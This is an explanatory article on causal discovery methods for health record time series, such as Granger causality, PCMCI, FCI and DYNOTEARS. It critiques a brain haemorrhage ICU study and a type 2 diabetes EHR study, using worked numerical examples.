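# Causal discovery on health record time series for diagnosis and early warning

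## Health records as time series, and what a causal graph claims

Causal discovery uses algorithms to infer from data which variables affect which others. The output is a causal graph, in which an arrow (or edge) from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Medical researchers run these algorithms on electronic health records (EHRs), which hospitals and clinics use to store each patient's measurements, diagnoses and treatments. They hope to get graphs that a doctor can read, either to support a diagnosis or as part of an early warning system, which is software or a score that flags patients likely to deteriorate soon.

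Many of the methods for causal discovery on time series come from outside medicine. The economist Clive Granger introduced one of the founding ideas in the 1960s, and climate scientists developed one of the most popular current algorithms. Both were designed for cleaner data than hospitals collect.

### What the record holds

A widely used public example is MIMIC-IV, a database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a release with 431,231 hospital stays and 73,181 intensive care unit (ICU) stays between 2008 and 2019. *M3*, an article on a tool for querying the database, reports about 546,000 hospitalisations and 94,000 ICU stays in a later release. For each patient, the tables hold charted vital signs, blood results, microbiology cultures, drug orders, infusions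 with their rates and start and end times, urine and other outputs, procedures such as mechanical ventilation, and free-text notes.

These streams are recorded at very different rates. Laboratory results continue through the whole hospital stay, but frequent vital signs exist only for the time in intensive care, and even there the rate changes with treatment. Johnson and colleagues plot the stay of one patient admitted after a cardiac arrest, whose temperature readings are concentrated in the first part of the ICU stay because staff were controlling the patient's temperature. HiRID, a database from Bern University Hospital, has an entry every two minutes, whereas a once-daily blood test leaves 23 of every 24 hourly slots empty.

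An algorithm that relies on causes preceding effects also needs roughly correct time stamps. Each bedside entry in MIMIC-IV records both the time the measurement applies to and the time staff validated it. A prescription shows when a doctor ordered a drug, but the dose may have been given later or never, and the barcode system that logs administration reached every unit only by 2016. Diagnosis codes are even less useful for timing, because professional coders assign them for billing after reading the signed notes. A code for kidney failure therefore does not show when the kidneys failed.

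An early warning system turns the values received so far into a number. The simplest systems score each vital sign by its distance from normal and add up the scores. Machine-learning versions estimate the probability of an event in the coming hours, such as death, transfer to intensive care, or sepsis (life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection). If the number exceeds a chosen threshold, the system alerts a nurse or doctor.

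### Why a risk score leaves people wanting more

A predicted probability of 0.4 can prompt a doctor to check on a patient, but it doesn't help the doctor decide what to do next, and it can come from a pattern that would be dangerous to act on. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) describes a well-known case in which models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients did do better in the training hospitals, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A triage system that sent them home because of their low scores would have removed the treatment that made the scores low. A graph with an arrow from asthma to intensive treatment, and another from treatment to survival, would have let a clinician see the problem.

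Researchers also hope that causal relations will last longer than correlations. Mesinovic and colleagues cite a widely deployed sepsis alert that had to go offline during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients changed and the statistical relationships behind the alert shifted. The underlying physiology presumably did not change, but it is unclear whether a graph learned from the same records would have captured that physiology or just the old mix of patients.

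Correlation is enough for an alarm that only has to warn. If a fast pulse reliably precedes kidney failure, it is a useful warning sign whatever the reason. A causal graph is worth adding only when someone wants to explain the alarm, treat the patient based on it, or use the system at a different hospital.

### Observing a value and setting it

The standard formal account is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. As Hasan, Hossain and Gani (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data*, lay it out, the model has four parts: background variables U, which factors outside the model determine; variables V inside the model; a set of functions F; and a probability distribution over U. Each inside variable gets its value from its own function,

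v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i),

where pa_i stands for its direct causes, or parents. Drawing an arrow into each variable from each of its parents gives the causal graph.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, as a treatment does. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines it as replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. On the graph, this removes all the arrows into X.

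P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among patients who have X = x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y if every patient were given that value. The economist Guido Imbens makes the same distinction in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) and points out that the conditional distribution follows directly from the joint data. Finding the interventional distribution also requires a graph or some other assumption.

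*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a small model in which observing X and intervening on X lead to very different probabilities for Y. A hidden cause U is present with probability p, X and Y each copy U, and there is no arrow between X and Y. Suppose U is an infection that 30% of patients have, X is fever and Y is confusion. Every patient with a fever is confused, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. If we artificially warmed all the patients until they had a fever, the infection would not spread and 30% of them would still be confused, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.3.

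When the record does contain the common causes, it is often possible to get from one quantity to the other. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on causal discovery for time series, give the condition. A set of variables Z is a valid adjustment set if

P(Y | do(X = x), Z = z) = P(Y | X = x, Z = z).

If Z is a valid adjustment set, comparing patients with and without X who are alike on Z gives the effect of X. The graph determines which sets are valid, so a wrong graph misrepresents the causal relationships and can also lead someone to adjust for the wrong variables.

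### Granger causality, and a heart rate that harms no kidney

Granger's idea avoids interventions altogether. One series Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other beyond what the other recorded histories already predict. For series X and Y, with Z standing for everything else on record, the condition is

Var(Y(t+1) | past of X, Y and Z) < Var(Y(t+1) | past of Y and Z),

where Var is the variance of the prediction error. In the classic version the analyst fits two linear regressions. One predicts Y from its own last Q values, the other adds the last Q values of X, and an F-test decides whether the additional terms reduce the error by more than chance would.

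Prediction is a weaker thing than causation, and a made-up patient shows why. Inflammation, which nobody records, raises the heart rate after one hour and raises creatinine (a blood marker of failing kidney function) after three. Write I for inflammation, H for heart rate in beats per minute and C for creatinine in mg/dL:

H(t) = 80 + 10 · I(t − 1) + e(t)

C(t) = 1.0 + 0.2 · I(t − 3) + n(t)

Let I vary independently from hour to hour with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the noise terms e and n have standard deviations of 5 and 0.1. (Real inflammation persists and real creatinine moves more slowly. The figures are there to keep the arithmetic short.)

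Creatinine's own past doesn't help predict it, so without heart rate the error variance is the full variance of C, which is 0.04 from inflammation plus 0.01 from noise, or 0.05. Adding the heart rate from two hours earlier improves the prediction because H(t − 2) depends on I(t − 3), the same hour of inflammation that drives C(t). H(t − 2) accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the variation in I(t − 3), so the inflammation term shrinks from 0.04 to 0.008 and the error variance falls by 64%, from 0.05 to 0.018. Two days of hourly readings would normally be plenty for the F-test to detect this. Creatinine adds nothing to the prediction of heart rate, because it responds to inflammation later. The result is a one-way arrow from heart rate to creatinine with a two-hour lag, which looks like a causal effect even though inflammation drives both.

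Suppose the monitor shows a heart rate of 100 at noon. The regression predicts a creatinine of 1.32 at two o'clock, compared with 1.00 for a patient whose heart rate is 80. A doctor who read the arrow as causal might give a drug to slow the heart to 80 and expect a creatinine of 1.00. But the inflammation that raised the noon reading happened at eleven and will still affect the kidney, so the expected creatinine at two is still 1.32. In Pearl's terms, E[C(t + 2) | H(t) = h] rises with h, while E[C(t + 2) | do(H(t) = h)] is 1.00 for every h. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) warns more generally that when a third process drives two others, a Granger test can connect them even though manipulating one would not change the other.

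Recording the inflammation exactly would remove the false arrow, since heart rate adds nothing once I(t − 3) is known. Recording it imperfectly would only weaken the arrow. With a blood marker about as noisy as the heart rate, adding heart rate to the regression still reduces the error variance from 0.018 to 0.014. Imperfect recording is more likely in a hospital, where most of what doctors mean by "how sick the patient is" is recorded through partial measurements.

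One variable can predict another without causing it, even when there is no hidden common cause. Butler and colleagues give a pair of noiseless equations in which X drives Y and Y has no effect on X, yet X can be calculated from two successive values of Y. A Granger test would give the wrong causal direction, from Y to X. Because physiology is noisy, this error is less of a concern than a missing common cause.

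### How the algorithms find edges

Constraint-based methods work by eliminating edges. The PC algorithm (named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour) begins with an edge between every pair of variables. It removes an edge if the two variables are independent, then if they are independent given any one neighbouring variable, then any two, and so on. The remaining edges form a skeleton without arrowheads. Some directions follow from the pattern of independences. If A and B are independent until one conditions on C, their edges to C must both point into C. Other directions can't be determined this way, because a chain A → B → C and a fork A ← B → C imply the same independences. Time order helps a great deal, because an edge between an earlier and a later value can only point forward.

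FCI, or Fast Causal Inference, starts the same way but allows for hidden common causes. It runs additional tests and returns a graph with more kinds of edge. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unrecorded cause, and a circle marks an end of an edge that the tests could not determine. Given only the heart rate and creatinine series above, a time-series version of FCI would put an arrowhead at creatinine and a circle at heart rate. This result is correct but of little use to a doctor, because it means that heart rate may affect creatinine or the two may share a hidden cause.

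PCMCI adapts PC to long, slowly changing series. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* because adding variables to a Granger-style regression rules out more false explanations but also makes real effects harder to detect. Their example is the effect of Pacific Ocean temperatures on air temperatures in British Columbia, a link that climate scientists already understand. The regression approach found the link in 53% of simulated runs when the analysis included one redundant variable, and in 40% when it also included six irrelevant ones. PCMCI's detection rate stayed above 80%. PCMCI first runs a PC-style search to pick a short list of likely parents for each variable. It then tests each candidate edge, say from heart rate at t − 2 to creatinine at t, while holding fixed the other likely parents of creatinine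 and the likely parents of heart rate. Conditioning on the parents of the supposed cause prevents false links that arise because a series resembles its own past. On the imaginary patient, however, PCMCI would report the false edge, because no recorded variable accounts for it.

Noise-based methods infer causal direction from the shape of the random scatter. The best known is LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y is x plus noise with the same even spread. If we predict y from x, the errors look alike at every x. If we predict x from y, the errors vary with y: at y = 2 both x and the noise must equal 1, so there is no error, while at y = 0 x could be anything from −1 to 1. Only the true direction leaves errors independent of the predictor. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, this asymmetry vanishes and the method cannot determine the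 direction. VARLiNGAM extends the idea to time series by combining ordinary lagged regression with effects inside a single time step. *Causal discovery from time series with hybrids of constraint-based and noise-based algorithms* (Bystrova, Arbel and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure as finding a causal order through repeated regressions and independence tests, then discarding unnecessary predictors.

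Continuous-optimisation methods treat the whole graph as a table of numbers and adjust all of them at once. DYNOTEARS, the time-series member of the NOTEARS family, models each variable as a weighted sum of other variables at the same moment (weights W) and of all variables at earlier moments (weights A). It minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. The nonzero weights are the edges. Same-moment effects could form a loop, so the method also requires

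h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where W∘W is W with each entry squared, tr is the sum of the diagonal and d is the number of variables. The exponential adds up the strength of every closed path of every length, so h is zero exactly when no loop exists. Because h is smooth, ordinary gradient descent can replace a search through an astronomical number of graphs. There is a catch that matters for laboratory data. Bystrova and colleagues note that rescaling the variables can change or even reverse the edges that NOTEARS infers, and Butler and colleagues give a similar warning for DYNOTEARS. Creatinine in µmol/L is about 88 times the same value in mg/dL. A graph that depends on which unit the laboratory prints is hard to defend as physiology.

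### What has to be true for the edges to be right

All of these methods except FCI and its relatives assume causal sufficiency, which means that the record contains every common cause of the variables in it. The heart rate example violates only this assumption. Runge and colleagues acknowledge that their output is "causal" only relative to the included variables. Butler and colleagues recommend FCI-type methods where analysts suspect unmeasured drivers, and they give the ICU as an example. These methods require more computation, which usually restricts them to a modest number of variables. Their output is also vaguer, since a two-headed edge indicates that a hidden cause exists without identifying it.

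Faithfulness is the assumption that variables appear independent only when the graph implies it, not because two effects cancel. Suppose a fluid infusion raises a patient's blood pressure by 5 mmHg, and the nurse responds by reducing a drug that was supporting the pressure, which lowers it by 5 mmHg. The pressure does not change, so an independence test finds no link between fluid and pressure. PC and FCI require full faithfulness, while noise-based methods require only a weaker version. Runge and colleagues argue that a missing edge is more trustworthy than a reported one because it does not depend on having measured every common cause. That is probably true for ocean temperatures, but a missing edge deserves less confidence in intensive care. Staff there continually adjust treatment to keep pressure, glucose and oxygen near their targets, so effects often cancel.

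The sampling must also be fast enough and regular enough. If the imaginary patient's data are grouped into six-hour blocks, a cause and its effect two hours later will usually fall in the same block, so their time order can't show which caused which. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, extended PCMCI to edges within a single time step for data this coarse, but the direction of those edges has to be inferred from the pattern of independences. Coarse blocks can also lead to a reversed arrow. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) describes this happening to two events that fall into the same monthly bin. The analyst has some choice over the time step, and Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*,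 found that both classical and recent methods are sensitive to it and to how far back the algorithm looks.

Missing values can also lead to errors in the causal graph. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ITSY*, ran DYNOTEARS on a small artificial system. With complete data, it recovered the graph perfectly. They then removed time steps and filled the gaps with zeros. With two steps missing, a true lagged edge disappeared because the method was predicting zeros from real values. With a third missing, a false same-moment edge appeared to compensate for the lost one. Gaps affect other families of methods too, because independence tests need variables measured together and noise-based methods need aligned observations. Xu and colleagues' remedy fills each gap using the algorithm's current estimate of the causal model, but it assumes that values go missing at random. Health records can violate this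 assumption because doctors order tests when they are worried, which also causes problems in the diabetes records discussed later.

### Window, summary and time-varying graphs

The last common assumption is that the causal structure stays the same over time. If it does, a short template called a window graph can represent a patient's whole stay. A window graph has a node for each variable at each lag and shows, for instance, heart rate at t − 2 pointing to creatinine at t. A summary graph has only one node per variable, so it would show heart rate → creatinine without the lag. Summary graphs may contain loops, as when blood pressure affects a drug dose and the dose affects blood pressure. In a window graph, the arrows in that loop all run forward in time or stay within one time step. Clinicians usually see the summary graph, partly because it is easier for them to check. Bystrova and colleagues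 observe that experts can generally judge whether one thing causes another but seldom know the exact delay.

A patient's values can change while the causal structure stays the same. Creatinine, for example, can climb for a week without any change in the causal relationships that drive it. The assumption of a stable structure fails when those relationships change, as they often do in critical illness. Once a ventilator sets the breathing rate, the arrows from blood chemistry to breathing disappear, just as they do under do(). A time-varying causal graph lets edges or their strengths change over the course of illness. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) describes an early approach that divides the series into regimes at random, runs PCMCI separately on each, and revises the division step by step. Newer methods let the graph change in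 other ways, but there is less data for each regime or moment than for the whole series.

Hospital data raise the same problem across patients. Butler and colleagues note that most time-series methods expect a single recording of one system, such as one patient followed for a very long time. Hospitals instead have short recordings of thousands of patients. Researchers can pool these recordings, which assumes that one graph fits every patient, or learn a separate graph for each patient from the hours of data recorded during that patient's stay.

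## Separate causal models for 98 brain haemorrhage patients

In *Causal Structure of Brain Physiology after Brain Injury from Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Claassen, Rahman and colleagues (2016), a team of doctors at Columbia University and computer scientists at the Stevens Institute of Technology, learned a separate graph for each of 98 comatose patients. The patients had subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain, often from a burst blood vessel, and were admitted to Columbia's medical centre between June 2006 and October 2013. Comatose patients can't say how they feel, but brain probes and bedside monitors produce hundreds of thousands of readings during a stay. The researchers wanted to find out whether these readings could show how the injured brain and the rest of the body affect each other.

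The probes measured intracranial pressure (the pressure inside the skull), the oxygen level in brain tissue, brain temperature, blood flow, and water content, which rises as the brain swells. Other monitors recorded arterial pressure, heart rate, breathing, exhaled carbon dioxide and body temperature. Eighty patients had an oxygen probe, but only 37 had the probe for blood flow, water content and brain temperature.

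Claassen and colleagues averaged each signal over one-minute intervals and analysed days 0 to 3 after the bleed separately from days 4 to 7. This split follows the usual course of the disease. *Subarachnoid hemorrhage*, a 2026 review, divides the damage into early brain injury and delayed ischaemia, in which parts of the brain run short of blood days later. Thirty-one of the 98 patients developed delayed ischaemia. Monitoring began three days after the bleed on average, and a patient who started then contributed at most a day of data to the first period. Twenty-five patients contributed no brain data to that period.

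The recordings also had gaps, because devices fail and staff disconnect them to treat patients. The team filled gaps of up to 30 minutes by combining two estimates. One continues the rhythms in the variable's own past. The other finds the five most similar moments in the record, comparing variables at lags of up to an hour, and uses their values. To check the method, the team deleted known values from nine fairly complete recordings. The average error nearly doubled as the missing share rose from 5% to 50%. Even accurate filling can distort the causal results. If the blood pressure from ten minutes earlier helps fill a gap in brain oxygen, the filled data contain a ten-minute link between the two, which may then appear as a discovery in the results of the causal search.

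### How the causal significance measure works

The algorithm comes from Samantha Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Stevens. *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures* (Kleinberg and Mishra, 2012) describes the original version, which handles yes-or-no events such as a neuron firing. Kleinberg's *A Logic for Causal Inference in Time Series* extends it to effects with numerical values, and the haemorrhage study cites this extension.

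The analyst first sorts each possible cause into ranges such as low, normal and high. The algorithm then tests one possible cause against one effect at a set delay, such as high carbon dioxide against intracranial pressure 5 to 10 minutes later. If the average pressure after high carbon dioxide differs from the overall average, high carbon dioxide counts as a potential cause, though so far the algorithm has found only that the two are correlated and that one comes before the other.

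It then compares each potential cause c with its rivals. For every other potential cause x of the same effect e, the algorithm looks only at the moments when x is present, and subtracts the average effect without c from the average effect with c. The causal significance of c is the mean of these differences:

ε_avg(c, e) = (1/n) · Σ_x ( E[e | c and x] − E[e | not c and x] ),

where E is an average, n is the number of other potential causes, and the sum runs over all of them. For a yes-or-no effect, probabilities replace the averages.

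Suppose high carbon dioxide, a fast heart rate, fever and low blood oxygen are the potential causes of raised intracranial pressure in an imaginary patient. Only carbon dioxide really matters. The pressure averages 25 mmHg after minutes with high carbon dioxide and 15 mmHg after other minutes. Carbon dioxide is high in 80% of the minutes with a fast heart rate and in 20% of the rest, whether or not the patient has fever or low oxygen. (Fever and low oxygen pass the first screen because they are more common when the heart is fast.) The calculation for heart rate is:

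| Condition held fixed | Pressure after a fast heart rate | Pressure after a slower heart rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High carbon dioxide | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Fever | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| Low blood oxygen | 23 | 17 | 6 |

The score for heart rate is (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4 mmHg. Carbon dioxide makes a difference of 10 whichever of the others is present, so its score is 10. The ranking is correct, but heart rate has no effect on the pressure, so its score should be 0, as it would be in a regression that included all four conditions.

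The score goes wrong because the algorithm holds the rivals fixed one at a time, so a single rival that explains the whole effect contributes only one term to the average. Kleinberg and Mishra acknowledge that a cause can still score highly when this happens. They chose this method for practical reasons, since holding everything fixed at once means comparing moments that agree on every other factor. Twenty yes-or-no factors have more than a million combinations, but four days contain only 5,760 minutes. They also considered dismissing a cause as soon as any one rival explained it. That rule would correctly remove heart rate here, but they thought it too harsh when an effect has several genuine causes.

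The score also depends on what else the monitors record. If the imaginary patient had eight more irrelevant measurements that behaved like fever, the score for heart rate would rise from 4 to about 5.5. If nobody measured carbon dioxide, it would rise to 6.

A threshold therefore has to separate the genuine causes from the other candidates. Kleinberg and Mishra set it from the spread of scores across many candidates, assuming that most are false. This worked well on simulated recordings of neurons. In one network with 641 candidate links, only the ten genuine links scored more than three standard deviations above zero on the standardised scale. Across all the simulations, fewer than 1% of the reported links were false, compared with 51% for a Granger test.

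*Fast and accurate causal inference from time series data* (Huang and Kleinberg, 2015) had already introduced a revised measure that uses the connections between the scores instead of evaluating each relationship alone, and reported fewer errors and a roughly tenfold gain in speed. The haemorrhage study still evaluated each relationship individually. Claassen and colleagues present this as an advantage because a mistake in one edge can't spread through the rest of the graph. They also tried dynamic Bayesian networks, which fit the whole graph together, but these either fitted the noise in each patient's data or found very little.

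### What the graphs contained

In the first period, the arrows into intracranial pressure came from brain oxygen, heart rate, breathing rate, carbon dioxide, blood oxygen, temperature, the pressure in the large veins, and cerebral perfusion pressure (the pressure that drives blood through the brain). Low perfusion pressure was the most frequent cause of a rise in intracranial pressure. Brain oxygen depended on variables that affect its supply, such as arterial pressure and heart rate, and on body temperature, which affects how much oxygen the brain uses. Breathing affected heart rate, and temperature and arterial pressure affected each other.

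Most of the edges outside the brain persisted into the second period, and many new ones appeared between the heart and the lungs. Intracranial pressure now affected heart rate, whereas earlier it had affected nothing. The link between brain oxygen and intracranial pressure disappeared. In the paper's results, this link had run from oxygen to pressure, but in its discussion, it had run from pressure to oxygen.

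The finding of most obvious medical interest is that increases in brain water content, or swelling, mainly followed changes in venous pressure in the first few days and low brain oxygen later. Venous pressure is related to how much fluid is in the patient's body. Claassen and colleagues suggest that early and late swelling have different causes, in which case the treatments might differ too. The hypothesis is reasonable to test in a trial, but the evidence is thin. At most 37 patients had the probe, and the second period had brain data from 93 patients compared with 73 in the first. More data make weak links easier to detect, so an edge that appears only in the second period may also have been present in the first.

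### Edges from a formula or a shared probe

The edge from low perfusion pressure to high intracranial pressure has a more basic problem. No monitor measured perfusion pressure. The team calculated it for each minute as

CPP = MAP − ICP,

where CPP is cerebral perfusion pressure, MAP is mean arterial pressure and ICP is intracranial pressure. Suppose arterial pressure is steady at 90 mmHg, and at noon the intracranial pressure jumps from 15 to 32 and stays there for half an hour. Perfusion pressure falls from 75 to 58, which is below the study's normal range of 60 to 90. At ten past twelve the intracranial pressure is still 32. The record now shows low perfusion pressure followed by high intracranial pressure, although all that happened is that the intracranial pressure rose and stayed up.

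Claassen and colleagues anticipated the objection, replying that the formula relates values at a single moment, whereas their method requires a cause to come before its effect, and later pressures need not depend on earlier ones. But intracranial pressure that is high now will often still be high in ten minutes, and then the formula creates a lagged link as well. Runge warns that when a series depends strongly on its own past, common discovery methods can produce more false positives. Including past intracranial pressure among the rival causes would help only a little, because it would contribute one term to the average. The study's ranges also put every pressure of 20 or more in the same category, so even that term would not distinguish a pressure of 22 from one of 32.

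Part of the edge may still be real. When too little blood reaches the brain, its vessels widen, which increases the blood volume inside the skull and can raise the pressure there. A doctor would need to know how much of the edge comes from this mechanism, because the graph seems to support raising arterial pressure with drugs to lower intracranial pressure. That could work if the vessels respond normally, but otherwise it can raise intracranial pressure as well. A better test would leave out perfusion pressure and check whether a fall in arterial pressure precedes a rise in intracranial pressure, given the exact intracranial pressure beforehand.

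The arrows from brain temperature to blood flow and water content probably reflect how the three were measured. One probe measured them all, and it estimates flow and water content from how heat spreads through the tissue. Claassen and colleagues acknowledge that this relationship likely depends on the technique.

### Chance findings and treated patients

The study used a p-value cutoff of 0.05 for each patient's scores, without the correction for multiple testing that Kleinberg's method normally includes. Claassen and colleagues explain that each patient's model is a separate family of hypotheses and that the algorithm calculates scores only for causes that have passed the first screen, so the number of tests in each step was not large. The usual correction would also have been difficult to apply, because it needs a great many candidates to estimate the spread of false scores. *DOMINO* (2023),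 which describes a visual tool that uses the same measure, reports that there are rarely enough candidates to do this.

Still, the number of tests was probably large. The search covered delays of up to an hour in 12 five-minute windows. A patient with 12 recorded variables has 132 ordered pairs, or 1,584 possible relationships across the windows, before counting separate low and high ranges. Even if the screen removed three-quarters of them, a 5% error rate would produce about 20 false edges in a patient with no real ones. The screen may make this worse, because it selects pairs that already look related in the same data.

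The paper's diagrams give the number of patients with each edge, but an edge can recur in many patients by chance. If the 12 tests were independent, an unrelated pair would have at least one significant window in 46% of patients. The true figure is probably lower, since neighbouring windows contain much the same information and some pairs are never tested. A useful comparison would be to shift one series by several hours, which breaks any real short-term link, and count how many patients still have the edge.

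Treatment is another source of misleading edges. All 98 patients were on ventilators, 91% received drugs to raise blood pressure and 77% received drugs to lower it. The team collected medication data but left drugs out of the graphs. A sedative that lowers blood pressure within minutes and slows breathing a little later could therefore produce a false arrow from blood pressure to breathing, just as the unrecorded inflammation linked heart rate to creatinine. Claassen and colleagues accept that treatment may partly explain the links between circulation and breathing, and those involving temperature. They also take it as a sign of robustness that familiar relationships still appear when treatment controls the patients' physiology so tightly. That is plausible for breathing and carbon dioxide, where the physiology is well established, but it can't support an unfamiliar edge that staff routines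 might have produced.

Tight control can also hide real effects. The researchers expected blood oxygen to affect brain oxygen but found no such edge, probably because staff kept blood oxygen nearly constant. Their method would also miss effects that take less than a minute or more than an hour. They point out that a graph can't show whether a response is part of the damage or the body's attempt to limit it, and that it may take trials to find out.

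### Why the patients' graphs differed

Most edges appeared in only some of the patients, and some variables raised another variable in one patient but lowered it in a different patient. If these differences were biological, they could help doctors choose treatments. The team therefore used k-means clustering to group similar patients by characteristics such as age, severity, brain swelling and outcome. The groups did not correspond to which edges the patients had, and patients who shared an edge were no more alike than patients picked at random.

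Claassen and colleagues interpret the variety as reflecting how much these patients differ. Chance would also produce variety, and so would differences in the signals, because the algorithm found fewer edges in signals that varied little or whose behaviour drifted over time. Equipment is another possible explanation, because each score is an average over the other recorded variables. Two patients with identical physiology but different probes can therefore get different graphs. The study did not check whether two halves of one patient's recording give the same graph, which would have been a direct way to separate stable differences from noise.

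The group's later work treats missing variables as a central problem. Stevens Institute of Technology's *BIGDATA*, a description of a follow-up project, says missing variables had prevented the researchers from learning a single model for all patients. In *Using Domain Knowledge to Overcome Latent Variables in Causal Inference*, Zheng and Kleinberg (2019) give an example from type 1 diabetes in which unrecorded exercise can lower blood glucose and also make people eat, so eating appears to lower glucose. When the researchers simulated a hidden common cause of this kind, Kleinberg's original algorithm wrongly inferred a causal link between the effects of that cause.

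The method uses existing knowledge about the missing variable. For example, given that a meal can raise glucose within 15 to 45 minutes, it estimates when unrecorded meals happened, checks the assumed relationships against the data, and then runs the causal search on the completed record. In simulations with 20 variables, 2.9% of the edges it found were false, compared with 88.7% for a time-series version of FCI. The comparison favours the new method because it received mostly correct information about the hidden variables. In real data from 17 people with diabetes, it detected 67 meals, and 60% of them came before a glucose rise large enough to be a plausible effect of a meal.

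A variable missing from one patient's record is often present in another's. *Causal inference for time series datasets with partially overlapping variables* (Gomez, Claassen and Kleinberg, 2025) uses this overlap to repeatedly reconstruct the missing series and reweight the edges of each patient's causal graph using evidence from the others. The method made the fewest false discoveries of those compared on simulated data. On stroke patients in a neurological ICU, it found fewer implausible causes of an important complication and ranked the plausible ones higher. Plausibility is a weak standard, because an algorithm can score well by agreeing with what doctors already believe, but nobody knows the true graph for these patients.

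Using data from other patients works only if the same relationships hold across patients, and the 2016 study had found some that reversed direction from one patient to the next. Doctors also have reasons for monitoring some patients more closely than others, so a reconstructed brain oxygen series would use data from patients who needed the probe to estimate values for patients whose doctors may have decided they didn't need it.

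## Type 2 diabetes and the effect of record-keeping

The monitors in the brain haemorrhage study recorded continuously, but most of a health record consists of entries that someone decided to make, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a blood test. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A novel method for causal structure discovery from EHR data*, tried to learn a causal graph of type 2 diabetes from such entries. They chose diabetes because clinical trials had already established many of its causes and effects, so they could check the graph against known results.

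The team, from the University of Minnesota and the Mayo Clinic, built the graph from the records of 57,332 Mayo patients in Rochester, Minnesota. For external validation, they repeated the analysis on 79,486 patients of Fairview Health Services, a separate health system in Minneapolis. Besides age and sex, the Mayo data covered 23 kinds of yes-or-no event: diagnoses such as diabetes and stroke, drug treatments for diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats, and abnormal measurements such as a systolic blood pressure of 140 or more.

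### Diagnosis dates and the order of events

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data* that the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis. The disease may have begun years earlier. Suppose a man's blood glucose has been high since 2001, but nobody tests it until he has a heart attack in 2006. His record shows the heart attack before the diabetes, so an algorithm that treats diagnosis dates as onset dates could infer that heart attacks lead to diabetes. Another problem is that a patient who has had diabetes for ten years gets the same billing code at each visit as someone who has just developed it.

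Shen and colleagues therefore discarded most of the timing information. They defined two windows of two years each, 2003–2004 and 2006–2007 at Mayo, and 2008–2009 and 2011–2012 at Fairview. An event is pre-existing if the patient had it in or before the earlier window, and new if it appears only in the later window and the patient was under observation in the earlier one. If paperwork reverses the order of two diagnoses by a few weeks, both will usually fall in the same window and the error will have no effect. The man with the heart attack is a harder case, because his diabetes went undiagnosed for five years, which is longer than a window.

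The next step is to decide which events tend to come first. A preprint of the study, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2020), *A novel method for Causal Structure Discovery from EHR data*, gives the rule. Among patients who have both A and B by the later window, A precedes B if

P(A but not B in the earlier window) / P(B but not A in the earlier window) > w,

where w is a threshold that the analyst chooses. Suppose 1,000 patients have both obesity and diabetes by the later window. In the earlier window, 300 of them had only obesity and 60 had only diabetes, so the ratio is 5. (The other 640 had both or neither at that point, which reveals nothing about the order.) Obesity precedes diabetes, and the algorithm may draw an arrow only in that direction.

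It draws the arrow only if doing so also improves the fit of the whole graph. The search starts with no edges and keeps adding the permitted edge that most improves the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 ln L + ln(n) · |G|,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the graph, n is the number of patients and |G| is the number of edges. Lower is better. To calculate L, the algorithm takes the patients who do not yet have an event and uses logistic regression to predict who will develop it from its parents in the earlier window. With 57,332 patients, a new edge has to lower −2 ln L by about 11 to be worth its penalty. This is close to Granger's idea with only two time points, and an unrecorded common cause such as diet can mislead it in the same way.

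The method suits chronic diseases because it assumes that a condition persists once it has begun. Its results also depend on which patients remain in the data. The study looks for causes of heart attack and stroke, but every patient needed a blood pressure reading after the later window, which excludes anyone who died of either during that window.

### What counted as a correct edge

For comparison, the team used Fast Greedy Equivalence Search (FGES), a standard algorithm that adds edges as long as they improve a score, then removes edges as long as that improves it further. If both directions of an edge score equally, FGES leaves the edge undirected. The team ran FGES on the raw Mayo data and on the transformed data, and their own search on the transformed data. They repeated each analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples, made by drawing patients at random with replacement.

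| Method | Edges in at least half of the samples | Edges with no dominant direction | Precision | Recall of effects known from trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGES, raw data | 125 | 45% | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| FGES, transformed data | 75 | 24% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| New search, transformed data | 64 | 0% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The transformation and the new search contributed about equally to the gain in precision. The 0% is less impressive because the precedence rule allows only one direction for each pair, so an arrow can flip between samples only when each of the two events comes first about equally often.

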